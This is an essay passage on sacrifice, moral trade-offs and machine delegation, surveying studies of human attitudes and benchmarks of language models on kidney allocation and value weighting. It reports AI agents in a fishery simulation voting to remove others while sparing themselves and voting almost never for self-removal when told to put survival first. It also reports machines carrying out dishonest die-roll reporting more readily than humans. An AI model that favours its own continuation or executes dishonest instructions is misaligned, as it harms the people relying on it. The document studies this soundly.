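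Approving of a sacrifice is different from requiring it. Most people would probably call the bystander a hero if he jumped, but not a wrongdoer if he didn't. Judith Jarvis Thomson used a similar case to question whether he may sacrifice anyone else. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* describes a version in which the bystander at the switch can let the trolley run over five people, turn it on one other person, or turn it on himself. Thomson argued that a bystander who wouldn't turn the trolley on himself may not turn it on the other person. If she is right, people who approve of sacrificing one stranger for five should first ask what they would give up themselves.

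Some evidence suggests that many people who approve of killing one person to save more wouldn't give up much themselves. *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* includes a study in which 283 Americans judged eight dilemmas about such killings. In four of them, the killing would also save the killer's life. In one of these, a parent hiding from soldiers can save everyone, including himself, only by smothering his crying baby. Participants then judged a dilemma about self-sacrifice. Taken together, the paper's studies found that people who approved of the killings showed no greater impartial concern for others than people who didn't.

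### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

A person can reject consequentialism because it would require her to give up a leg for a stranger, or to push a man off a bridge. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) developed a questionnaire that separates these two objections. They collected 94 statements from the literature on utilitarianism and asked eleven moral philosophers, including Singer and Kagan, how well each distinguished utilitarians from other people. They then gave 77 statements to 960 people online and looked at which answers tended to go together. The final questionnaire has nine statements, and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7.

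Five of them measure *impartial beneficence*, the belief that everyone's good matters equally and that people must make sacrifices for it. Three are about personal sacrifice. According to these, a person must give up a leg if that is the only way to save someone's life in an emergency, should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone whose kidneys have failed, and does wrong by keeping money she doesn't really need when it could do others a great deal of good. The other two are that people should care equally about everyone on the planet, and that failing to help is as wrong as doing harm.

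The remaining four statements measure *instrumental harm*, the willingness to harm some people for the sake of others. One is that it is permissible to torture an innocent person to get information that would prevent a bomb from killing hundreds.

In the general public, these two attitudes are only weakly related. Their correlation was 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In a second sample of 282 people, 50 scored above the midpoint on both, 67 only on beneficence, 47 only on harm, and 118 on neither. People with more empathy tended to score higher on beneficence and lower on harm, and people with more psychopathic traits tended to score higher on harm. But the two attitudes were closely related among 81 philosophers and graduate students who specialised in ethics, presumably because these specialists had noticed that one theory implies both.

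Joe and Sally's case divides in the same way. Someone can think that Joe must give up his kidney and also that nobody may take it from him, and 67 people in the second sample leaned towards holding both views. Verdicts on trolley cases would therefore be poor training data for a machine that had to judge how much people owe. They show how willing people are to sacrifice one stranger for several, but very little about what people think they must give up themselves.

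The scale doesn't show where people draw the line, either. Someone who refuses to give a leg for one life might give a finger, or give the leg for twenty lives. Two people could also get the same beneficence score even if one agreed mostly with the statements about sacrifice and the other with the rest.

### What people say and what they give

A person who agrees that it is wrong to keep money she doesn't need may still keep it. Kahane and colleagues mention that the median amount people in Britain gave to charity was £168 a year, when the median salary was about £27,000. That is roughly 0.6 per cent of the salary, whereas many members of the effective altruism movement, which Singer's work inspired, have pledged at least 10 per cent of theirs.

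*What we say and what we do* compared real and imagined choices about hurting someone for money. One group predicted whether others would be more or less likely to avoid causing pain if the money and the pain were real. The researchers expected this group to say that people would behave better when the choice was real, and expected an experiment to show the opposite. In the experiment, people did act more selfishly when the choice was real. *Moral Chivalry* describes a version of the task in which the decider starts with £20 and makes twenty choices, each about how much of £1 to give up to protect someone else from a shock. The experimenters then multiply whatever she has left by up to ten, so giving up all of it could cost her £200.

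People are more generous in imagination because an imagined gift of £200 lets them think well of themselves without giving up money they could spend on a holiday. Asking what is right is also different from asking what someone will do. Omar may sincerely believe that he ought to give away a third of his income and never do it. Hypothetical answers are still useful. Even when participants only imagined the shocks, they were more careful with other people's pain than with their own. Such answers may therefore be better evidence of which sacrifices people find harder than of how large a sacrifice they will make.

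Whether the gap shows bias in one's own favour depends on whether people may count their own good for more than a stranger's. If Ruth has a prerogative to do so, she makes no mistake, and a consequentialist who calls this bias is assuming that his own theory is true. A better test is whether people judge themselves by the standard they apply to others. In 2024 Dong and Bocian asked people about decisions that a person and an AI had made together and that had gone morally wrong. People held the AI more responsible when they imagined that they had done the wrong themselves than when they thought somebody else had, which looks like bias on any moral theory.

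### Do people want machines to make moral decisions?

When researchers ask people whether machines should make moral decisions, most say no. In 2018 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people preferred humans to make such decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, report that this preference persisted even when the machine's decision turned out well. Bigman and Gray argued that people object because they think a moral decision requires a complete mind, which can both reason and feel, and don't believe that machines have one. People objected less when a human supervised the machine.

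Simon Myers and Jim Everett, who had helped develop the Oxford scale, published experiments in 2025 in which people trusted artificial moral advisers less than human ones. People also trusted both kinds less when the advice was utilitarian. Even participants who agreed with an AI's advice expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human. An AI adviser that told Ruth to go abroad might therefore have trouble persuading her, however good its argument was.

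Hüholt and Szech studied what happens when people face a moral decision and can pass it on. Their two experiments had 5,639 participants. In the first, 800 people, mostly students in Karlsruhe, chose between two donations. By default, the researchers would give $5 to the Against Malaria Foundation for one child's mosquito net. Participants could instead have them give $7 to Helen Keller International for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers carried out the choices of about one participant in ten.

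Before choosing, half the participants could delegate the decision to an AI and half to another participant, whose own choice would then count for both. Anyone who delegated would never learn which charity got the money. Seventeen per cent delegated to the AI, and 6.75 per cent to the other person. The researchers told some participants that they were choosing which of two donation vouchers to destroy, but this made no significant difference.

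The second experiment repeated the test with some 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, and 27.8 per cent delegated to the AI compared with 18.3 per cent to a person. This time the decision was hypothetical for half the participants. Making it real raised delegation to the AI from 25.9 to 29.7 per cent and lowered delegation to a person from 20.7 to 15.9 per cent. Hüholt and Szech say that people were "40% less likely" to delegate to AI when the decision was hypothetical, but that figure comes from comparing these two opposite changes, and delegation to the AI alone changed by less than four percentage points.

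The researchers think people used the AI to avoid responsibility and persuaded themselves that it was good at making such decisions. Participants who delegated felt less responsible than those who decided for themselves, especially when they delegated to an AI. Participants also rated the AI's decision-making ability from 1 to 5. Among those who could delegate to it, the average was 2.63 when the decision was hypothetical and 2.81 when it was real. Among those who could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 in both cases. The researchers had assigned people to these groups at random, so the real decision probably caused the higher rating.

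The effect is small, however, and may have causes other than self-deception. Participants whose decision was hypothetical knew they would never have to choose a charity, so they may have thought less about the task. Participants could also reasonably believe that an AI knows more than a student about how many lives vitamin A saves. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, while only 4 per cent of those who delegated to a person said the person would.

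The participants didn't know how the AI worked. Hüholt and Szech had trained it on the choices of participants who decided for themselves, so people who hoped it would judge better than another participant were getting an imitation of other participants' judgement.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Bigman and Gray found that people don't want machines to make moral decisions, while Hüholt and Szech found that people would sooner delegate one to a machine than to a person. These findings are compatible, because even in the second experiment about 70 per cent of the people who could delegate a real decision to an AI kept it, and participants on average rated the AI's ability below the middle of the scale. Most participants seem to have shared the usual doubts about machines. A minority delegated anyway, and that minority was larger when the alternative was another participant.

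How people treat a machine also depends on what they compare it with. In a survey about medicine, the natural comparison is with a doctor, but Hüholt and Szech's participants had to compare the machine with a stranger who had no more expertise than they did. Several may have thought that if a human was going to decide, it might as well be them. The results could be quite different if the choice were between an AI and an experienced charity evaluator.

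People also answer from different positions. A participant facing a hard choice can escape it by delegating, which someone judging a machine from outside has no need to do. In the second experiment, 41 per cent of those who found the choice very difficult delegated it, compared with 17 per cent of those who found it very easy. People who would have to live with the decision may see it differently. Freisinger and Schneider (2024) gave participants a hypothetical decision about layoffs. Those who decided on their own behalf were more willing to leave it to an AI than those who decided for somebody else, but the people whose jobs were at risk preferred a human.

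Hüholt and Szech's participants had nothing to lose, since the researchers paid for both donations. Omar would pay for his own donation, so he has a reason to care which answer the machine gives, as well as a reason to avoid making the decision himself. He might eagerly delegate to a program he expects to be lenient.

Nils Köbis and colleagues found in 2025 that delegation can encourage this kind of dishonesty. They paid people more for reporting higher die rolls, whether or not the reports were true, and let them use a machine to make the reports. People asked for more cheating when they could give the machine a broad goal, such as making as much money as possible, than when they had to specify exactly what it should report. A broad goal let them get the money without telling the machine to lie. When people gave instructions in ordinary language, machines carried out completely dishonest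 ones far more often than human agents did. Omar could do something similar by asking his program to be "realistic" about what he can afford. If it then recommended $2,000, he would never have had to say that he wanted to give so little.

### Does the human with the final say decide?

Many people would accept machine decisions more readily if a human had to approve them. But the automation bias that might stop Omar from checking his program's arguments can also stop a supervisor from overruling a machine. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes drivers who followed satellite navigation into rivers and students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency. In an experiment at Volvo, almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road.

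These examples are about attention and trust in physical situations. A doctor reviewing a moral recommendation may be more careful, but she may also have much less time than she needs. Suppose a hospital's program decides which patients get intensive care, and a doctor must approve each decision. If the program produces 240 decisions in an eight-hour shift, she has two minutes for each, including reading the patient's notes. She will probably look for obvious mistakes and approve the rest, so in nearly every case the program will determine how one patient's chances are weighed against another's.

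Self-interest can have the same effect as haste. Hüholt and Szech cite evidence that people tend not to correct a machine's decision when it benefits them. They also doubt that a human supervisor provides much protection if she welcomes the machine as a way to avoid responsibility. Overruling it would make her responsible for the decision again.

If something goes wrong, other people may hold her responsible anyway. Madeleine Clare Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for this in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a complicated automated system, the nearest human can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the system and the company that made it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. The pilots took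 much of the blame, although years of flying with automation had given them little practice at handling such an emergency by hand.

This is the reverse of a responsibility gap, because people blame somebody who had little control over the machine. Both can happen in the same hospital. The managers who bought the program may feel the decisions are no longer theirs, while the doctor who had two minutes answers to the patient's family. Her signature makes the system look accountable, though it gives her little influence over it.

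People can have a real final say over a program's recommendations, but this takes more than the ability to reject them. Airlines have learned to train pilots in how their automation fails and to have them fly by hand occasionally to keep their skills. A hospital could likewise have doctors rank some cases before seeing the program's ranking, and insert a few deliberately bad recommendations to check whether anyone catches them. If doctors approved most of the bad ones, the hospital would know that the program was making the decisions. The hospital would also have to give doctors enough time and make sure that those who often disagreed with the program didn't suffer for it.

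### What does acceptance justify?

The experiments would give a company little support for arguing that its AI has a right to make moral decisions because people willingly hand them over. The participants who delegated to Hüholt and Szech's AI agreed to let it choose a charity, but the children who would get a net or a vitamin supplement hadn't agreed to anything. A decision-maker can give up her own say, but that isn't consent from the people her decision affects.

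Acceptance means more when the person who accepts also makes the sacrifice. Omar's agreement is a good reason to let his program set his donation if he knows which multiplier it uses and can stop following it whenever he likes. Simmons's conditions for silent consent suggest that people should at least understand what they are agreeing to, but Hüholt and Szech's participants didn't know what the AI had learned from or how it chose.

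Acceptance also doesn't show that a machine judges well. Raz holds that an authority must help people act better on their reasons, and that they must be able to know that it does. If people think more highly of an AI when they have a decision they would like to escape, their confidence in it is weak evidence that it meets either condition. Dislike is also weak evidence that an AI judges badly, since patients might hate the idea of a program allocating kidneys even if it did so more fairly than any committee.

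Public attitudes matter for practical reasons. A tax or an organ register depends on people's cooperation, and a government that ignored widespread distrust might end up with fewer donors. Surveys can reveal that distrust and what would reduce it. But if a government let a program pick lawyers for compulsory relief work, it couldn't justify this to Ruth with a poll showing that most people approved, because most of them would not be lawyers.

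## What do current AI systems do when given these choices?

Many people who wanted a machine's opinion on Ruth's choice would now ask a chat assistant. These assistants run on language models, which are AI systems trained on text to produce text. The model would almost certainly answer, but its answer might change the next day or if someone worded the question differently. If so, it would have no stable policy for Ruth to rely on, and even a model with a stable policy could be wrong every time.

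Researchers have separately studied which answers AI systems give, how stable those answers are, and how good they are, mostly using dilemmas about other people's lives. Companies have since replaced many of the models in these studies, so the exact percentages may not hold for current systems.

### How researchers measure a model's tradeoffs

In a *forced choice*, a researcher describes a case such as Ruth's and lets the model answer only "go" or "stay". The answers are easy to count and to compare with people's. But the model can't suggest that Ruth go for two years and train a successor, and it can't answer that neither option is better.

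Language models pick their words partly at random, so researchers usually ask the same question many times. If a model answers "go" in 70 runs out of 100, the 70 per cent is how often it gives that answer to that wording, not how sure it is. The rate may not hold for other wordings. A model that answered "go" in all 100 runs might answer "stay" in all 100 if the options came in the opposite order.

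Researchers can also vary the facts between questions and work out which weights best predict the answers. On the earlier figures, Ruth would lose the equivalent of 5 good years by going, and each person she saved would gain 50. Suppose a model recommends going in 10 per cent of runs when she would save four people, 50 per cent when she would save ten, and 90 per cent when she would save twenty-five. The model is evenly split at ten people, who would gain 500 years in total, so it behaves as if her multiplier were 500 ÷ 5 = 100.

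A fitted weight summarises the answers but may not describe how the model produced them. The model might simply recommend sacrifice whenever the number of people reaches ten. A researcher could test this by doubling Ruth's loss. If the model still began recommending sacrifice at ten people, it would not be using a multiplier.

Graders can also score the model's explanation, for example by checking whether it considers what the charity's other candidate could achieve. This can reveal when a sensible verdict rests on silly reasons. But the explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its verdict, and good explanations can support opposite verdicts.

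### Who gets the kidney?

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared how AI models and people choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They took the cases and the human answers from earlier studies. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, all since superseded by newer models.

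In the first set of fourteen cases, each profile gave the patient's age (18, 32, 55 or 90), how much they drank before the diagnosis (up to two drinks a day) and how many family members depended on them (up to two). The researchers gave each model the whole set sixty times. In nine cases, the patients differed in only one respect. The models generally chose the younger patient and the lighter drinker, as most people did. The models were less predictable about dependents. Most people favoured the patient with more, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the patient with fewer.

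People's answers varied much more than the models' did. About 17.3 per cent of human answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2 per cent for Llama 3.3 and 6.2 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the lowest and highest figures among the models. For a model, "the majority choice" means the answer it gave most often, so a low figure shows only that it answered consistently. Claude 3.5 Haiku could disagree with most people about dependents and still have a low figure.

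The researchers compare one model's repeated answers with the answers of many different people. This may seem unfair, since one person asked sixty times might also repeat herself, but they reply that a hospital using a model would consult the same one every time. Suppose 60 per cent of people would give a kidney to patient A over patient B, and a thousand similar pairs come up. If a different person decided each case, patients like B would get about 400 kidneys. A model that always sided with the majority would give them none. That would be an improvement if A really had the better claim, but hard on patients like B if the majority was wrong.

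The second set of cases combined two ages (30 or 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month or five a day) and two states of health (no other major problems, or skin cancer in remission). This makes eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. The researchers had answers from 289 people and ran each model thirty times. Every model agreed with people about which two profiles should come first and which two should come last.

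In the cases in between, people tended to treat age as more important than drinking, while many models did the opposite. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. People generally favoured the young, but might choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer.

A model that always puts age first has no exchange rate between age and drinking, since no amount of drinking could change its choice. Such a rule is very stable, but few people would defend it in every case. It would give the kidney to a 69-year-old heavy drinker ahead of a healthy 70-year-old.

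The third set came from a study designed to find contested cases. When one patient had the advantage in every respect, more than 90 per cent of people typically agreed, and the models chose the same patient. When the considerations conflicted, most models often chose the patient that the majority of people had rejected. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient could work afterwards, and less to obesity and time spent waiting. A model's agreement with people in easy cases is therefore weak evidence that it will agree with them in hard ones.

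### Models seldom decline to choose

Dickerson and colleagues also offered a third option, flipping a coin. People chose it in most of the cases, while the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but still much less than people. The researchers then replaced the coin with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", and the models still rarely chose them.

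Some people may flip a coin because they think the patients' claims are equal or, in Chang's sense, on a par, and others may just not want to be responsible for the choice. A doctor would want to know when the claims are equal or on a par, but she would rarely learn this from a model that almost always names a patient.

Training can change this, though not very precisely. The researchers used answers from 132 people who had each judged forty pairs of patients. They trained four smaller models on each person's first thirty answers and tested how well the models predicted the other ten. The most improved, Qwen-3-14B, went from 58 to 77 per cent correct. A decision tree, a much simpler kind of program, reached 78 per cent after learning from the same data.

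When people could also flip a coin, Qwen-3-14B improved from 45 to 66 per cent. The models had never flipped a coin before training, but did so quite often afterwards. More than 60 per cent of their coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than three quarters of the coin flips people had made. Some of these errors may be unavoidable, since people disagree about when a coin flip is appropriate. But a model that flips a coin in the wrong cases could lead a doctor to reconsider easy decisions while deciding the hard ones itself.

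Real choices also tend to have more than two options. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two options to each of 307 dilemmas. One was a compromise that kept something important from both sides, and the other changed the problem, for example by involving somebody the original description had left out. Ruth might compromise by going for two years, or change the problem by persuading her law firm to lend the charity a whole team.

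Human participants chose one of the added options about 60 per cent of the time. So a forced choice between "go" and "stay" can suggest that a person or model prefers one of them when they would have chosen neither if they could.

The fifteen models, which included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the added options 41 per cent of the time when people had written them and 82 per cent when GPT-5 had. Human participants chose them 60 and 62 per cent of the time. The two groups of options belonged to different dilemmas, so Choi and colleagues don't claim that authorship caused the gap. The dilemmas might explain it, but then people's choices would probably have changed more too. If models do favour options that other models write, asking one model to check another's compromise is a weaker safeguard than it seems.

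### Exchange rates and weights

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to find a model's exchange rates between outcomes. The researchers asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then scored each outcome so that the difference between two scores predicted how often the model would choose one over the other. They used the scores to calculate how many lives in one country were equivalent to one life in another. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life.

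An invented example shows how such an exchange rate is calculated. Suppose the score for saving *n* people is ln *n* in country A and ln *n* + 2.3 in country B, where ln is the natural logarithm. Saving one person in B then scores 2.3. Saving ten people in A scores about the same, because ln 10 is about 2.3, so the exchange rate is about ten people in A to one in B. This rate depends on assuming that scores rise with the logarithm of the number saved, and another curve fitted to the same answers could give a different rate.

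Forcing a choice may also create a preference where there was none. If a model has no reason to rank one stranger's nationality above another's but must name somebody, any habit could decide its answer, such as naming the poorer country. The fitted scores then turn that habit into an exchange rate. Putting each country first half the time corrects for a preference for the first option, but not for a habit like this. The kidney experiments suggest that the forced format isn't always the cause, since models rarely chose a coin flip even when it was available. A rate also means little if the model follows a rigid rule like DeepSeek's preference for the young. And a model that favours Japanese patients when choosing between two lines of text would not necessarily do so when running a hospital.

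Fitted weights are more informative when researchers start from a theory of how people make the same choice. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, borrowed one from psychology about telling someone what you think of their cake. It assumes that a speaker scores each possible remark like this:

score = *w*₁ × information + *w*₂ × kindness + *w*₃ × impression

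The last term is how well the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. Leaving that term out, suppose the cake was awful and the speaker has three possible remarks:

| Remark | Information | Kindness | Score with equal weights | Score with 0.9 on information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 5 | 1 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| "It wasn't amazing" | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
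| "It was amazing" | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who weights both aims equally will probably choose the indirect remark, while someone who cares mostly about information will probably choose the blunt one. The researchers inferred each model's weights from how often it chose each remark. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o4-mini and two Gemini Flash models. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

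Instructions to be informative or kind moved the weights in the expected direction, but much further in models than similar instructions had in people. Models that reasoned before answering generally leaned more towards information. In a separate test on two small models, most of the change in weights came during the first quarter of the training meant to align them with people's preferences. The starting model seemed to matter more than the training examples.

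Murthy and colleagues found that their weights predicted new answers better than randomly chosen weights did, which is a weak test. The weights can also describe only the aims that the theory includes, and a model might avoid "terrible" simply because the word is rare in polite text. Still, the same approach could work for sacrifice. Researchers could vary what a user would lose and what others would gain, fit a multiplier to the model's answers, and compare it with one fitted to people's answers to the same questions.

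### A fishery that can't feed everyone

In the kidney cases, the model loses nothing whichever patient it chooses. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) instead puts each model in a role where it might have to sacrifice itself. Five AI agents, each run by a language model, share a simulated lake for twelve rounds, and each needs seven fish a round. The fish they leave behind double in number, up to the lake's capacity. In the harshest version the lake holds 56 fish, so the agents can take only 28 a round if the lake is to refill, which is enough for four agents but short of the 35 that five need.

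The agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. In the standard games, which included easier versions of the lake, they proposed 464 laws that could remove members and passed 13. Agents also treated themselves differently from others. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, voted for 85 per cent of its own proposals that would remove another agent and 3 per cent of those that would remove the agent that wrote them.

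Rehm then ran a more controlled test with a single ballot on a law that removes one named agent, either the voter or another. Rehm varied only how scarce fish were, which agent would be removed, and a short note at the top. The figures below show how often models voted for removal. The first two columns of figures combine all three levels of scarcity.

| Note | Removing another agent | Removing oneself | Removing oneself when the lake can't feed five |
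|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 15% | 34% |
| Duty to the community | 56% | 51% | 91% |
| Put your own survival first | 63% | 1% | 2.5% |
| The removed agent will not survive | 40% | 8% | 22.5% |
| Removal requires a proven violation and a warning | 22.5% | 5% | 14% |

Rehm describes the difference between 91 and 2.5 per cent as the effect of a single sentence, though each note is a short paragraph. The note about duty also praises members who pass such laws and promises that the community's survival will reward their sacrifice. Rehm therefore treats its effect as an upper limit on how much wording can change the vote.

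Each figure in the last column comes from 80 ballots, ten from each of eight models. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and Mini, Qwen 3.5 122B and Flash, and Mistral Large 3 and Small 4. They are newer than the models in the kidney study, but all came out before July 2026, and several are small versions of larger systems. All eight models showed the same pattern. With the note about duty, every model voted to remove itself in at least seven of its ten ballots. With the note about self-interest, six models never did, and two did once each.

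Without a note, the models accepted their own removal 4 per cent of the time when there was plenty of fish and 34 per cent when there was too little. That difference makes sense, because removing a member of a well-fed community saves nobody. But the notes had a larger effect than the shortage. The models followed the notes fairly consistently, while their views about when an agent should sacrifice itself were much less stable.

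Smaller details also affected the votes. In another test, Rehm used a law from one of the games that could remove an agent when the lake ran low. When the ballot showed that a named agent would be removed at once, 8 per cent of votes were in favour. When the ballot named nobody and the removal would happen only in a later round, 55 per cent were in favour. The models had generally noticed what the law did, since two thirds of the explanations for votes on the delayed version mentioned the removal. They also reported an ethical concern on more than 90 per cent of the single ballots, whichever note they had seen, so a model can express concern about a sacrifice and still vote for it.

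People are also sensitive to wording, as one of the electric shock experiments showed. The agents in the fishery are only characters in a story, so a vote for removal isn't generous in the way Ruth's going abroad would be. The result matters more for the advice models might give people. Rehm didn't test advice to users, but if it changes as easily as these votes, a company could make the same model tell Ruth to go or to stay by adding a paragraph she never sees.

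The community's reserves also affected whether agents proposed sacrifice. When Rehm started the harshest game with 100 units in a shared treasury, the agents proposed far fewer removals, and the share of communities that lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving rose from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. Letting the models reason at length raised the share to the same figure, but all eleven communities that succeeded this way had removed members.

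### How much do small changes matter?

Rehm's notes tell the models what to prioritize, so it is unsurprising that the answers change. A stricter test changes only details that should not affect the answer. When Dickerson and colleagues described patient B before patient A, Claude 3.5 Haiku switched to the other patient in five of the fourteen cases, while Gemini 2.5 Pro never switched. Changing the order of the questions made Gemini 2.0 Flash switch in six cases. Nearly all the switches happened when the patients had different numbers of dependents. The models also disagreed most with people and with each other in these cases.

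In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested whether a model contradicts itself when it answers several questions in the spirit of one moral theory. In one of their four scenarios, a hospital director can fund either palliative care for ten dying children or a clinic that would save fifty adults a year. They wrote nine questions for each scenario, three each to suggest duty-based, utilitarian and virtue-based thinking. They put the 36 questions to three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-OSS-20B), translated the answers into formal logic, and compared them in pairs.

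The researchers' headline figure is a contradiction rate of up to 78 per cent, or seven of nine pairs, in one scenario with duty-based questions. Across all four scenarios, they found contradictions in nine of 36 pairs for duty-based questions and seven of 36 for utilitarian ones.

Some of these contradictions may not be real. In the scenario with the highest rate, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her he is at the shop. Nokhiz and colleagues asked whether "this" is morally correct, in one question after stressing that lying breaks a duty to tell the truth, and in another after stressing that telling the truth would put a rule ahead of protecting her. "This" therefore refers to lying in the first question and to honesty in the second. Llama answered the first that it depends on motives and consequences, and the second that honesty must be weighed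 against harm. The researchers count this as a conflict, but a sensible person could hold both views.

The experiments give good evidence that wording can change a model's answers in contested cases, but they don't support a single figure for how inconsistent models are. Gemini 2.5 Pro's steady answers in the kidney cases also show that some models are less affected than others by such changes.

### Good reasons for either answer

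A model that gave the same answer under every wording could still have a bad policy, and agreeing with most people isn't enough to show that its policy is good. Most people might be wrong to hold drinking against a patient, and a model that gives more weight than people do to years of life gained might be right.

*MOREBENCH* (2025) grades a model's reasoning, which avoids having to name the right verdict. Fifty-three people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. A criterion might credit a model for noticing someone the decision affects, or penalise it for recommending something illegal. Each has a weight from −3 to 3. For models that reason before answering, the researchers mainly graded that reasoning, or a summary of it where the company doesn't release the original.

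On average, the fourteen models met 81 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but only about 48 per cent of those for explaining how competing considerations fit together, which is what Ruth would most need help with. GPT-5 mini met 71 per cent of the criteria for being helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 met just 32 per cent, partly because it often planned a balanced analysis without suggesting what to do. Newer models have since replaced both. The models' scores were almost unrelated to how well they did at mathematics or programming, so a company can't use those results as evidence of moral judgement.

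Another AI system scored the models, and it sometimes disagreed with human experts about whether a model had met a criterion. Models that reason at greater length also have more chances to mention things that earn credit, which may be why smaller models often beat larger ones from the same company.

To check whether the criteria favoured one side, the researchers had experts argue for opposite conclusions in thirty of the dilemmas. The two groups of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a negligible difference. A fair test of reasoning should score both sides about equally, but this means a high score doesn't show which conclusion to accept. Two models could both reason well about Ruth's case and still disagree about whether she should go abroad.

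A hospital could fairly easily check whether a model's choices stay the same when the patients are listed in a different order or the question is reworded. It could also grade the model's explanations. Neither test would settle whether a patient's drinking should count at all, so somebody would have to decide that before the hospital used the model.

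## Who should set the tradeoff when one machine acts for many people?

A hospital that writes a rule about patients' drinking into its software decides for every patient the software ranks, while a doctor making the same judgement at a bedside decides for only one. The hospital may therefore have reason to choose differently from the doctor, and its patients have more reason to ask who gave it the right to choose.

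### Acting for one user or for everyone

Today's machines cannot take moral responsibility for their choices, so *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) treats them as *moral proxies*, which choose on behalf of some person or group. It is often unclear whom they act for, which Thoma calls the *moral proxy problem*. A self-driving car could be a proxy for its owner, who would otherwise be driving, for the company that programs a million such cars, or for the government that regulates the company.

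The problem matters mainly because owners and governments can want different choices. Thoma argues that such differences can be reasonable when outcomes are uncertain. In one of her examples, a rescue centre can send a team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. Going to the second saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma thinks a human coordinator could reasonably prefer to save one person for certain.

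Suppose a company programs rescue centres that will face the same choice again and again, and that what happens at one accident doesn't affect the others.

| Number of choices | Saved by always choosing the first accident | Saved on average by always choosing the second | Chance that the second saves fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 17% |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | Less than 0.1% |

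A company that always chose the safe option would almost certainly save fewer people over a hundred choices, fifty fewer on average. Thoma finds that much caution unreasonable.

Her other example is a car approaching someone stumbling along the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing this person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Thoma expects many drivers to stay in lane, because that rules out killing two. But if the situation came up 100,000 times, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200.

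Programmers usually build a machine to get the best average score. Thoma points out that this treats the machine as a proxy for whoever oversees all its uses, though few programmers have considered whose proxy it should be.

The cautious coordinator's case may also be weaker than it looks, because caution spares the coordinator the thought of having saved nobody but doesn't improve the victims' chances. Suppose one of the four victims could choose the centre's rule before learning which accident he would be in. If the team always went to the first accident, he would have a one in four chance of surviving. If it always went to the second, he would have a three in eight chance. So even when the choice comes up only once, the victims have a reason to prefer that the team go to the second accident.

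Thoma does not say that machines should always act for their overseers. If they do, companies and governments gain control over choices that individuals used to make, and a car's owner may have to live with the memory of a death caused by a choice she would never have made. If they act for their users instead, more people will almost certainly die. Whom the machines act for also affects who is to blame. It seems unfair to hold designers responsible for the extra deaths if they made the cars cautious because owners wanted that, or to hold owners responsible for a gamble that makes sense only across thousands of cars.

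### Whose cars should sacrifice their passengers?

In Thoma's examples, neither the coordinator nor the car's owner is in danger. When the machine might sacrifice its own user, people also have a selfish reason to disagree about the rule. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans about such cases. In one, 76 per cent of 182 people thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of people the car would save.

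But people were less willing to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more people. In one survey, 259 people imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member, and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car on a scale up to 100. The median rating was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them. In another survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several programs. The program that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as one to buy.

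Someone who thinks such a sacrifice goes beyond what morality requires can approve of it without wanting to make it. But these participants also wanted other people's cars to make that sacrifice, and as pedestrians they would have benefited from a risk they preferred not to take as passengers.

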